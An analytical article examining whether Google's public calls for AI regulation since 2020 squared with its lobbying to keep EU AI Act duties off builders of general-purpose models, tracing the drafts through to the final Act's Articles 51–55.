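# Google's public calls for AI regulation and its lobbying on the EU AI Act

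## The planned EU law and Google's first calls for regulation, 2018–2021

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Google has said publicly since January 2020 that governments must regulate AI. In 2022 and 2023, however, it urged EU lawmakers to place the Act's duties on firms that apply general-purpose AI (AI with many uses, such as a large language model) and few or none on firms that build it, such as Google. Whether this contradicted its earlier calls for regulation depends on what it asked for in 2020 and how the planned law divided responsibility.

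### How the EU makes a law, and what the Commission proposed

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts and proposes laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, then each work out a position on the draft. In the Parliament, members called rapporteurs steer the text while others propose amendments; in the Council, the country holding the rotating presidency writes compromise drafts. Negotiators from both then meet the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues to agree on one text, which the Parliament and the Council must approve. Companies can therefore try to change a law at several points, and big technology firms tried at every stage of the AI Act, according to *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory (the Observatory), a Brussels group that researches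 and campaigns against corporate lobbying.

The Commission announced an AI strategy in April 2018, set up a group of outside experts that June, and in February 2020 published a White Paper, a consultation document with options for a law. It formally proposed the Act in April 2021. The filings listed in Google's *Policy perspectives* include replies to the White Paper (28 May 2020), an early assessment of the legal options (September 2020), and the proposal itself (15 July 2021).

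In the proposal the Commission sorted AI systems by the risk of what people would use them for, on four levels:

| Risk level | Consequence | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Ban | Social scoring, manipulation, some facial recognition |
| High | Conformity assessment before sale | AI in education, hiring, justice, migration |
| Limited | Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes, emotion recognition |
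| Minimal | Voluntary code of conduct | Spam filters, video games |

A conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, and the firm that made the system often carries it out itself. Schyns estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of AI systems would be high-risk. Most of the rest would have faced light duties or none.

The Commission gave most of the duties for high-risk systems to the provider, the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Lighter duties went to the deployer (called the "user" in the 2021 draft), the firm or public body that uses the system in its work. With ordinary software, the division is clear. A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants is the provider of a high-risk system, and has to document its training data and pass the assessment. The employer who buys the program is the deployer.

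The software company might, however, rent a large language model from Google rather than train its own. The same model also drafts emails and translates menus. It has no intended use of its own, so a regulator cannot assign it to one of the four risk levels. Because the software company gave the system its purpose, it would have the provider's duties, including responsibility for training data it has never seen.

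The Commission deliberately left general-purpose AI out of the text. According to Council minutes that the Observatory obtained, it did not define the term because "only high-risk use is regulated." The Council added the concept in its first compromise draft in November 2021.

### Google's seat on the expert group

Google had taken part in the preparations from early on. The expert group of 2018–2019 wrote non-binding ethics guidelines and policy recommendations for the Commission. According to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), 26 of its 56 members represented business, 21 were academics and six came from civil society organisations. Google's representative, Jakob Uszkoreit, proposed copying part of the company's ethics guidelines into the group's text, but the others refused. Sabine Köszegi, a professor in Vienna who sat on the group, told EUobserver that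 the guidelines themselves were fine but that Google's conduct in practice made people angry.

A dispute over "red lines", uses of AI that the EU should ban, had more effect on the result. Thomas Metzinger, the German ethicist who led the work on red lines, said industry representatives threatened to leave if the document kept the word "non-negotiable". The chair, a former Nokia executive, told Metzinger to remove it, and the group listed "critical concerns" instead.

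The Observatory argues, and Schyns repeats, that industry dominated the group and that large technology firms used it to influence the first draft of the Act. Business held slightly under half the seats, so the claim of dominance depends partly on another EUobserver finding, that at least nine of the academic and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to big technology companies. Two of those academics, Luciano Floridi and Andrea Renda, denied that the money had affected their advice. The evidence against Google in particular is thin. The one proposal that EUobserver traced to Google's representative failed, and Metzinger did not single the company out. The Commission still included outright bans in its 2021 proposal.

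### Pichai's article and speech of January 2020

A year before it called for regulation, Google mostly defended self-regulation. In its 2019 white paper, *Perspectives on issues in AI governance*, the company saw some role for government but expected self- and co-regulation, within existing law, to be enough "in the vast majority of instances".

Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and, since recently, of its parent company Alphabet, changed the emphasis in a Financial Times article dated 19 January 2020, *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI*. Pichai (2020) wrote that AI "needs to be regulated" and that it was "too important not to". Google was still quoting a version of the line on its EU policy page in August 2026. Pichai repeated the message in Brussels on 20 January in a twenty-minute talk hosted by the think tank Bruegel, *Partnering with Europe on responsible AI* (2020). He was also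 due to meet Margrethe Vestager there, the commissioner then preparing the AI rules. Vestager had already fined Google more than €8 billion in competition cases (Drozdiak, 2020, *A.I. needs to be regulated*).

In the article, Pichai called for "proportionate" regulation that weighed possible harms against social benefits, especially in high-risk areas. He wrote that lawmakers could build on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which offered a "strong foundation", and on existing frameworks for medical devices, which were a good starting point. He wanted new rules for self-driving cars, but elsewhere he thought government should give broad guidance and let each sector work out the details.

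Pichai also called international alignment "critical". Foo and Chalmers (2020) reported in *Google owner calls for 'proportionate approach' to AI regulation* that the US government had that month issued guidelines to limit overreach by regulators and had urged Europe not to be aggressive, while the Commission was planning tougher rules. Aligning the two approaches would probably have meant a lighter European law.

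However, Pichai also wrote that companies such as Google cannot just build a technology and "let market forces decide how it will be used". Taken at face value, that gives the builder of a model some responsibility for what its customers do with it. But Pichai did not propose a legal duty, and he took no position on whether the builder or the user should answer to a regulator. The measures he went on to describe were Google's own AI principles of 2018, its fairness tests and its human-rights assessments of new products.

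Reporters immediately noticed that the call committed Google to little. *Google CEO calls for regulation of artificial intelligence* (2020), an Associated Press story published by PBS, noted that Pichai had made no specific proposals and suggested that the company might be hoping to head off a broad crackdown. Zakrzewski (2020), in the Washington Post newsletter *The Technology 202*, wrote that Silicon Valley's executives were embracing regulation "as long as the rules are written on their terms". The full column, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Google’s Sundar Pichai is the latest tech titan to embrace regulation* (2020), noted that the heads of Apple, Microsoft and Facebook had also recently asked for rules. In Zakrzewski's view, they did so because companies had accepted that regulation was coming and wanted a version they could live with.

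The harshest reading came in TNW's *Sundar Pichai offers a cryptic warning against over-regulating AI* (2020): the call for regulation was a warning against it, from a man who wanted governments to regulate his competitors. The dangers Pichai had picked, deepfakes and facial recognition, were fields where Google had little business to lose. That much is fair. The rest goes too far, since his examples of AI that does need rules were medical devices and self-driving cars, and Alphabet worked on both medical AI and, through its subsidiary Waymo, self-driving cars. (A firm that wants to put driverless cars on public roads does, admittedly, need new rules to do it.)

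### The filing of May 2020

The specifics came four months later. In the White Paper, the Commission had suggested binding requirements for high-risk AI and a two-part test that counted AI as high-risk if both the sector and the use were risky. In *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, the Scottish Government found the test clear but possibly too simple for complicated cases. The Commission also wanted to go beyond current law because, after more than 350 organisations had tried out the expert group's checklist, it concluded in its *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that existing legislation in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight.

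Google responded with a 45-page document, and the company's summary of it differs a good deal from the press reports. In the summary, a warm blog post called *Responding to the European Commission’s AI white paper*, Google applauded the Commission's plans for European research, welcomed its "risk-based approach" and offered "a couple of suggestions". It wanted a "more carefully nuanced" definition of high-risk applications and a different way of checking them. The Commission had in mind an assessment before an application reached the market. Google preferred to extend the reviews that regulators already ran, for instance on medical devices. Where no such review existed, which it thought would be rare, Google wanted to let companies assess themselves against official guidance, possibly with further scrutiny after launch.

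Foo reported for Reuters that Google called on the EU to use its current laws rather than draft new ones, leave the liability framework as it was, and drop the idea of mandatory requirements on matters such as training data. Google said such requirements would clash with privacy and copyright law. Rappler, reporting from Brussels, quoted Google's complaint that the Commission's definition of AI "effectively puts all contemporary software potentially in scope" and its request for a narrower one. The definition of AI determines which software the law covers, while the definition of high risk determines which of that software carries the heavy duties. Google wanted both definitions changed, but its blog post mentioned only the high-risk definition and left out liability and training data.

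Reuters made Google's position sound slightly firmer than it was in the filing. In the passages that Foo quotes, Google accepted that current law might have gaps and that new rules could fill them, provided those rules were "principles-based" and built on existing legislation.

About half of these positions had already appeared in Pichai's January article. He had asked for proportionality, for existing law as the base and for rules that varied by sector, so Google's argument against a single new regime should not have surprised anyone who had read past the headline. The position on self-assessment was only partly new. In January Pichai had urged every AI company to adopt "rigorous review processes", but as good practice rather than as a way to comply with the law. The narrower definition of AI, the position on liability and the objection to training-data requirements were new.

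The simple charge of contradiction therefore does not hold for 2020, because Pichai had never asked for a broad new statute and Google did not oppose all new rules in May. But the critics were right about the direction of Google's lobbying, since every new request would have narrowed the law. Pichai had raised none of these requests while newspapers were reporting that Google wanted AI regulated.

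### Builders and users

Google publicly said who should carry the duties in policy papers, which had a far smaller audience than the Financial Times. *Building a responsible regulatory framework for AI* (2020) argued that regulators should look at applications and their results, because regulating the underlying computer science too early could deprive society of the benefits. Google's *Recommendations for Regulating AI*, which came out some time after January 2020, concluded from this that the organisation deploying an AI application should assess its risks, since only the deployer knows the context, and should be "solely responsible" for any disclosure. A supplier of multi-purpose components would only have to ensure that its terms of sale did not stop a buyer from meeting those duties. Google compared such a supplier to a brickmaker, who cannot predict every building the bricks will go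 into.

The argument about context is strong, because Google cannot know that a customer is ranking job applicants with its model unless the customer tells it. The comparison with a brickmaker is weaker, because EU law requires brickmakers to test their bricks and declare the results, whatever anyone builds with them. A model, like a brick, can have faults before the customer gets it, and the customer may be unable to find them. Google conceded part of this in the same paper, proposing that independent auditors regularly check the internal governance of firms that develop AI as well as firms that use it.

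By the summer of 2021, Google was citing the proposed AI Act to argue against strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault. The Commission was considering wider liability for software. In its *Consultation on the inception impact assessment for adapting liability rules*, dated 28 July, Google argued that many of the problems would go away once the Act obliged providers and users of high-risk systems to meet requirements on data governance, documentation, transparency and human oversight. A year later, as Schyns reports, Google told the Commission that several of these requirements would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for general-purpose systems. The two statements are consistent only if someone other than the model's builder can meet the requirements.

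## Google's case against duties for general-purpose AI, 2021 to early 2023

Google welcomed the Commission's proposal in 2021. It said the risk-based approach struck "an appropriate balance" between preventing harm and promoting innovation, the New Statesman reported in 2022. Google had reason to be content because the draft placed no duties on companies that built general-purpose models and let others decide how to use them. When the Council tried to add such duties in 2022, Google objected.

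### The Council adds duties for builders

Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in late 2021, wrote the article on general-purpose AI in the first compromise draft. Many governments commented on the article, according to *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), a paper by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. France inherited the comments when it took over the presidency in January 2022.

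The French text went further and, as Schyns describes it, would have required the builder of a general-purpose system to carry out its own conformity assessment. The requirements were lighter than those for high-risk systems, and the assessment followed "internal control", in which a firm checks its own product. The Commission, which in 2021 had seen no need even to define general-purpose AI, now supported including it in the regulation. Minutes of a Council meeting on 17 May 2022 show that some governments welcomed the French move while others insisted that general-purpose AI should "not be covered by the regulation".

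Google had a lot at stake. Most of the debate was about the largest models, such as Google's PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3, but Mozilla (2022) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence Act* that the definitions under discussion also covered ready-made models for tasks such as recognising objects in images. Google, Amazon and Microsoft already sold such models through their cloud services, and many businesses used them.

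### What Google told lawmakers

In April 2022 Marian Croak, the Google vice president in charge of "Responsible AI", spoke at a Politico summit on AI that Google sponsored. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead rapporteurs on the Act, and Axel Voss, who followed the Act for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), were also on the programme. Croak said that "the balance of responsibility between users, deployers and providers" had to be clearer. According to Schyns, this reflected the position that general-purpose models should not have to meet the rules for high-risk systems, and that only a company that modified a model for a high-risk task should have to comply.

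The words that Schyns quotes are milder than that, and someone who wanted Google to carry more of the duties could have said them. They also use "deployer" loosely to mean any firm that adapts a model to a use, as the lobbying papers do. The Commission's draft, however, treated such a firm as a provider if it sold the result.

In private, Google was blunter, telling the Commission that the French proposal "completely shifts the burden to GPAI [general-purpose AI] providers". It also said it was worried that lawmakers would add too many criteria for assessing risk or lengthen the list of high-risk uses. On 11 July 2022 it sent the Commission a paper, *Feedback on general purpose AI systems*, which the Observatory later obtained through a freedom-of-information request.

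In the paper, Google argued that general-purpose systems have no specific intended purpose. It called them "purpose neutral" and concluded that they "are not themselves high-risk", in a passage quoted in *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules*, a TIME article by Perrigo (2023). Google also argued that builders would find the rules on data governance, human oversight and transparency difficult or impossible to meet, and warned that a high-risk label could harm consumers and hold back innovation in Europe.

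Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also raised AI with the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, when they met on 30 March 2022. He told her that transatlantic cooperation on responsible AI mattered even more after Russia's attack on Ukraine. Holder (2022), in *Meeting between Google and President von der Leyen*, requested the records of the meeting. The Commission's briefing files on Google for that day have titles on data protection, the Data Act, the Digital Services Act and liability for AI, but none that mentions the AI Act.

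Schyns does not mention Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, but the Commission has since released files with Walker's name in their titles. *Meetig with Google 2021-11-10* (Duffy, 2024), a request made for the German group LobbyControl, produced records of a meeting between Walker and Ylva Johansson, the home affairs commissioner. Duffy's second request, *Meeting with Google 2022-11-22*, produced papers on another meeting between the two a year later. The papers include a report that Google filed under EU rules on detecting child sexual abuse online, which may well have been the subject of the meeting. *Verstager Google Meeting 2022-10-25* (van Vucht, 2024), a request by a journalist at Follow the Money, produced an email about a meeting request for Walker and a report of Google's meeting with the staff of Commissioner Margrethe Vestager. The titles of these two files do not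 give the meeting's subject or who attended. According to a file title in van Vucht's *2023-10-04 Google Meeting*, Google discussed the AI Act with the staff of another commissioner, Thierry Breton, on 4 October 2023, but the title does not name Walker. The file titles show that Walker had access to the Commission, but they do not connect Walker with Google's position on general-purpose AI.

### A recruitment tool built on a Google model

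Take again the software company that rents a large language model from Google, and suppose that its tool summarises job applicants' writing samples. The company can send the model text and receive text but not look inside it. It also fine-tunes the model, training it a little further on samples and summaries from earlier applicants. (Mozilla works through a similar case, in which the employer does the fine-tuning itself.)

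| Text | Google's duties | The software company's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2021 | None | All of a provider's duties |
| French text, 2022 | A self-assessment against lighter requirements | A provider's duties for the finished tool |
| Google's proposal, 2022 | None | All of a provider's duties |

In all three cases the employer has only the lighter duties of a user.

Under the 2021 proposal, the software company can meet the requirements to arrange for human oversight and test the tool's accuracy. But it can't properly vouch for the training data or write the technical documentation, as the proposal also requires, because the original data and the model's design may be Google's trade secrets.

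The French text would have required Google to assess the model before selling it. The software company would still have been responsible for the finished tool, but it could presumably have used Google's assessment for the parts it could not see. Google therefore exaggerated when it complained that the text "completely" shifted the burden.

The Council's drafts also let a builder such as Google avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, an exemption Mozilla criticised. The Commission told Google about a similar exemption for builders who state that their system cannot be used for high-risk purposes. According to the minutes, this concerned Google, probably because it hoped to sell its models to banks, hospitals and recruiters and did not want to declare them unfit for such customers.

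Google's proposal would have put the software company back in the position it was in in 2021. Other governments and outside groups had already pointed out that the company could not do what the law required, and Google wanted lawmakers to choose that result deliberately.

### Could the builder comply?

Scholars agreed with Google that the law's categories fitted general-purpose models badly. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, traced the problem to "intended purpose", a concept from product safety law. It suited the statistical software that lawmakers had in mind, such as programs that score a defendant's risk of reoffending, but not GPT-3, which had come out ten months before the proposal. They wrote that adding rules for such models to a law built around end uses was "like trying to fit a square peg into a round hole". Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's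 board, made much the same point to Perrigo.

Neither of them used it to argue for an exemption. Boine and Rolnick thought the original draft was inadequate for the harms these models could cause, and recommended further changes to cover them. Toner also said that even the people who create the models "don't actually know what they can and can't do". That supports Google's claim that a builder cannot foresee everything, but a software company that rents the model knows even less about it.

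Google's July paper was about half right about what a builder can do in practice. Mozilla went through the recruitment case and found that neither firm could meet all the requirements alone. The paper was right that Google cannot design human oversight for a hiring process it has never seen, test the tool's accuracy on real applications, or account for the samples used in fine-tuning. But it also listed data governance among the requirements Google could not meet, and Google is the only firm that can meet that requirement for the original training data.

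Mozilla's answer was to split the duties. The builder would meet every requirement it could, undergo a conformity assessment, and give the next firm the information it needs. The software company would test the tool under realistic conditions and arrange for oversight. This proposal accounts for Google's point about context without making anyone responsible for data they cannot inspect. Google does not appear to answer it in the parts of its paper that Schyns and Perrigo quote.

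The Future of Life Institute wanted more than Mozilla did, including an assessment by an outside body before a model went on sale. It mainly argued that a flaw in one model spreads to everything built on it. Researchers had found an anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, for example, and such a bias could turn up in newspapers and teaching materials. Small firms would discover it only while experimenting. The institute added that assessing the model once would cost less overall than having hundreds of customers assess it separately.

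It also replied to the objection that a builder cannot predict how people will use its model. Under product safety law, manufacturers commonly have to consider "reasonably foreseeable" uses rather than every possible use. Hiring must count as foreseeable because the Act itself names it.

In April 2023 more than 50 institutions and experts opposed an exemption for general-purpose AI in an open letter published by the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. Opponents of the exemption told Perrigo that only the developers of such systems have real insight into how the systems are trained and can change how they are built. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a signatory, said an exemption would spare "the companies at the heart of the AI industry" from scrutiny of the choices they make during development.

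Some opponents of duties for model builders had no model to sell. Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the open copyright licences, called the duties unnecessary in *CC's Engagement on EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), arguing that the law would already cover developers who turn a model into a high-risk system. It was partly concerned about open-source software, where its argument is stronger because anyone can examine an openly released model. Mozilla also wanted to exempt open-source models, provided that the necessary information was public. Neither position gives much support to a company whose customers can only rent its model.

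Few institutions could afford to train general-purpose models, which might cost many millions of dollars each, and Brookings (2022), a Washington think tank, found that the field already depended on large technology companies. Both sides said they were protecting small European firms. Google's side argued that small firms might lose access to the models if the duties fell on the companies that built them. Its opponents replied that a small firm might not dare to use someone else's model if it had to take full responsibility for it.

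### Support from industry and Washington

Other companies and trade groups joined Google that autumn. On 27 September 2022 ten associations led by BSA (2022), a software industry group that Microsoft helped to create, urged the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI. They wrote that the proposals would overturn the risk-based approach, place "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI" and damage open-source development. Microsoft also signed an open letter to the Czech government, which then held the Council presidency, arguing that any section on general-purpose AI was unnecessary.

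Google is indirectly connected to the September letter through one of its ten signatories, Allied for Startups, whose sponsors included Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Sebastiano Toffaletti, head of the European Digital SME Alliance, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some firms in the alliance's network to sign. The alliance advised them against it because it thought that exempting the builders of general-purpose AI would leave small firms with the work of compliance. Allied for Startups replied that its sponsors had no vote on its positions and that the duties would also fall on many European startups. The second point is fair, since the definitions did not depend on a company's size.

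The US government also made this case in September 2022, in a "non-paper" (an unofficial statement of a government's views) sent to the Czech presidency. It warned that applying the Act's risk-management duties to all builders of general-purpose AI would be "very burdensome, technically difficult, and in some cases impossible", and asked the EU to distinguish between a system's original manufacturer and the organisation that puts it to a high-risk use.

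The non-paper's wording is close to that of Google's paper from two months before. Schyns suggests that industry had shaped Washington's view, pointing to the $70 million that large technology firms spent on lobbying Congress in 2021 and to Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who chaired a government commission on AI. This is plausible, but the report has no evidence that Google contributed to the non-paper. The US government generally preferred voluntary rules, and most of the companies that the European duties would have affected were American.

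### The Council defers, and the Parliament divides

The Council adopted its position in December 2022. It kept general-purpose AI in the Act but left the substance for later. The Commission was to consult, assess the impact and then lay down the requirements in an implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation that fills in the details of a law. Schyns estimated that this would take at least a year and a half and called it a win for the large technology companies. (She also expected the trilogues to produce no strict duties, a forecast that did not hold up.)

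Google's win was limited. *Stellungnahme Muller*, an opinion for the German parliament, quotes the Council's Article 4b, which applied to general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems". The article required builders to read every mention of a system's intended purpose as a reference to that possible use. The Council thus rejected the central argument of Google's paper, because a model could now fall under the rules without an intended purpose if someone could put it to a high-risk use such as hiring. Google had gained time and a second chance to argue over the details, but the Council had not accepted that builders should have no duties.

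In the Parliament, members had filed thousands of amendments by the summer of 2022, and those on general-purpose AI differed widely:

| Political group | Duties proposed for the builder |
|---|---|
| Greens; the Left | All duties for high-risk systems |
| EPP (centre-right) | A limited assessment, including risk management and data governance |
| Renew (liberal) | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity only |
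| ECR (conservative) | None |

Schyns observes that the parties right of centre echoed the industry's line about giving each responsibility to the right firm, but only the ECR's amendment gave Google what it had asked for. The EPP would have required data governance from builders of general-purpose systems, which Google had said they could hardly provide. According to the Future of Life Institute, Voss, the EPP member on the programme of the summit Google sponsored, had by May 2022 suggested bringing general-purpose systems into the law and sharing responsibility with their creators.

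### How far the Observatory's report can be trusted

Most of what is publicly known about Google's lobbying in this period comes from Schyns. She used documents that the Commission and the Council released on request, about a dozen interviews with Brussels insiders and experts, and records of lobby meetings from the Parliament's website. The documents are the strongest evidence because they include Google's own words. Google did not respond to the Observatory's request for comment, or to TIME's before its article appeared in April 2023.

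By mid-January 2023 members of the Parliament had recorded 1,012 meetings about AI with 551 lobbyists. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56 per cent of them, and academics, researchers and civil society groups for about a quarter. Google had the most meetings, with 28. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, was second with 18, ahead of Microsoft with 14.

These figures measure lobbying on the AI Act only loosely. Schyns counted a meeting if its entry mentioned AI or the Parliament's special committee on the subject, so many of the meetings may have had nothing to do with the Act, let alone general-purpose models. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* gives the period for the 56 per cent as 2019–22, which begins two years before the Act was proposed. Google's 28 meetings were less than 3 per cent of the total.

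The records are also incomplete, as Schyns acknowledges. Only rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs (the members who follow a law for the other political groups) had to report their meetings, and some did so only after she contacted them. The far-right Identity and Democracy group reported none. Parliamentary assistants, who do much of the drafting, did not have to report theirs, and one told Schyns that good lobbyists prefer to meet the assistants. The real number of meetings was certainly higher, but it is impossible to tell whether Google's share was also higher.

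The Observatory is a campaigning group and published the report alongside a petition against secret trilogues, which is a reason to be careful with its conclusions but not to doubt the documents it quotes. Its claim that the lobbying "certainly appears to have had the desired effect" needs the most care. Meetings show access, but to show an effect, Schyns would have to establish that governments changed their minds after hearing from Google. Some governments had already said in May 2022 that the Act should not cover general-purpose AI, two months before Google sent its paper. Google may have persuaded them earlier, or they may have reached that view on their own. Council diplomats do not have to declare their meetings with lobbyists, so the public record is not enough to tell which happened.

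## From ChatGPT to the final AI Act, 2023–2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, days before the Council put off its decision on general-purpose AI. By January an estimated 100 million people were using it every month, and its popularity took EU legislators by surprise, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The Parliament had not yet settled its own position, so it could still react.

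In March 2023 the Parliament's two lead rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed to classify as high-risk any AI system that could write complex texts without human oversight. A chatbot would have come under the same rules as software that ranks job applicants, whatever people used it for. Axel Voss of the EPP objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". Corporate Europe Observatory quotes him in *Byte by byte*, an investigation published shortly before the final deal and the main source on that year's lobbying. Members of the Parliament reported 67 meetings on AI in March, more than in any other month covered, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each.

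The Parliament then dropped the idea. On 11 May its committees agreed a text that instead set duties for "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, as Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) describes. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June. Under the new Article 28b, the provider of a foundation model would have had to show the authorities how it dealt with reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. It would also have had to check its training data for bias and reduce the model's environmental impact, Social Europe adds. Providers of models that generate text or images would have had to disclose that the content was machine-made and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

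The Observatory attributes the retreat from the high-risk label to the March lobbying. The timing fits, but the resulting Article 28b put duties on model builders regardless of how customers used their models, which Google had spent 2022 arguing against.

### Google in public and in private

Eight days after the committee deal, Walker (2023) presented a Google white paper in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*. He wrote that AI was "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well". He asked for "proportional, risk-based regulation" and praised the work of Singapore, the UK and the US standards institute, all of which relied on voluntary frameworks or existing regulators. He did not mention the AI Act. Later that month, Sundar Pichai and Commissioner Thierry Breton announced a voluntary "AI Pact" to cover the period before the Act applied.

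The papers Google sent to EU governments that autumn, which the Observatory obtained from Sweden, were far more specific. In early September Google wrote that the law should focus "only on the most capable foundation models", and only when they were deployed for high-risk uses. It called the copyright disclosure "unnecessary and difficult to implement" and objected to reporting environmental impact. It also wanted the transparency duties to cover only deepfakes, which would have left out chatbot text.

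In July 2022, Google had opposed any duties for builders. It now accepted that the rules would cover some models and tried to keep their number small. But the second condition undid much of this concession, because Google could have trained and released even its most capable model without any duties until a customer put it to a high-risk use.

In October Spain, which held the Council presidency, proposed three tiers of rules. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with the German company Aleph Alpha and two other firms, describes the first two as transparency duties for all foundation models and additional requirements for "very capable" ones. The third tier was for general-purpose systems "at scale", meaning those with very many users. Negotiators were considering regular checks of the very capable models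 by independent auditors. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten providers, including Google, would fall into this second tier.

Google replied in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023). According to the Observatory, the company wanted negotiators to reject the tier for advanced foundation models. In the paper's summary, however, Google asked them to reject the tier for systems at scale. For the most advanced models, it proposed a code of practice written by the Commission with industry and experts. Google said that if lawmakers insisted on an additional tier, they should define it by what a model can do and leave the details to "voluntary codes or similar fora". The Observatory therefore seems to have named the wrong tier, although replacing legal duties with a voluntary code would have greatly weakened the tier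 for advanced models.

Most of Google's paper is about how to identify risky models. The negotiators were considering a threshold based on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Google asked them to imagine two models trained with the same compute, one on carefully checked data with continuous safety tests and the other with neither. Both would fall on the same side of the threshold. Google also argued that a threshold would miss a small but dangerous model, since better algorithms could give the same performance with less compute, and it pointed to small models such as Mistral 7B that did surprisingly well. Google considered the number of users no better a measure, because nobody knows it until after release, and a few users in critical jobs can do more harm than millions with trivial requests.

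These are good objections. Google proposed testing the finished model, as with "crash tests for cars", instead of inspecting how the company had made it. But it conceded that such tests were "not commonly established or defined", so a law based on them would have had no working test at first. The comparison with cars also conflicts with the rest of the paper. European carmakers must satisfy an outside authority before they sell a new model, while Google opposed compulsory external testing. It argued that there were too few qualified testers, no settled standards, and a risk that testers would learn the secrets of several competitors.

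Google did accept some obligations. It recommended "requiring" companies to have a method for red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave to find its faults) and to disclose that method, instead of making them share the results. The Observatory's Bram Vranken overstated Google's position, at least as it stood by October, when he wrote in Social Europe that the technology companies had privately resisted "any form of regulation of foundation models".

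### Three governments and a speech in Brussels

The negotiations broke down on 10 November. France, Germany and Italy refused to accept stricter rules for foundation models (Verfassungsblog, 2023), and the Parliament's negotiators walked out. The three governments' joint paper called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, because they thought the risks lay in how AI is used and not in the technology. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* explains that companies would publish data sheets on their models, with the intended uses and the results of bias studies, and would have some leeway over sanctions.

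Kent Walker spoke in Brussels on 28 November, while the talks were still deadlocked. In *Seizing the AI opportunity in Europe*, Walker (2023) said that governments should compete to write "the best AI regulations" and not to finish theirs first. He repeated that AI was too important not to regulate, and he asked for frameworks that had "passed competitiveness checks" and for "proportionate, risk-based rules that build on existing regulations". He said Google was encouraged by government efforts, including the AI Act. He did not mention foundation models, which Foo, in *AI legal framework needs to promote innovation, senior Google executive says*, noted were one of the biggest open issues in the talks.

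Walker said nothing that contradicts Google's private papers, but in those papers Google gave "risk-based" a precise meaning. A "purely risk-based approach" looked at systems and their uses, so the law would regulate general-purpose AI "only when deployed in high-risk uses". In October Google had told governments that tiers for the underlying technology departed from the risk-based approach. Someone who heard Walker ask for risk-based rules could easily have thought that he wanted the riskiest models regulated.

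The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session. In a paper on merging its text with the Parliament's, the Council of the EU (2023) had observed that the Parliament's text, unlike its own, regulated the models before anyone built them into a system. The final Act mostly follows the Parliament in this, though it uses the term "general-purpose AI model". The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council approved it on 21 May. The rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025.

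### What the final Act requires

Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model has four duties:

- write technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these providers;
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
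- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rightsholders who have opted out;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if anyone may use, change and share them and their parameters are public. Their providers must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary.

Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks that come from the most capable models and can spread through the many products built on them. Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators can measure with benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The Commission can change this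 threshold as technology develops, and it can also designate models below it. According to the Commission, the threshold was meant to catch the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were making.

Article 55 also requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods (including adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the models against cyberattacks. The open-source exception does not apply. Providers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with either set of duties, but those that don't must demonstrate compliance to the Commission in another way.

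Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million, including Google.

### The recruitment tool under the final Act

A software company that rents a model from Google and sells a tool for summarising job applicants' writing samples is still the provider of that tool. It has all the duties for a high-risk system unless it can use an exception that negotiators agreed in principle in October 2023. The exception lets a provider decide for itself that a system in a high-risk field poses no significant risk. The company might argue that a summary only prepares a human decision, but this fails if the tool profiles the applicants.

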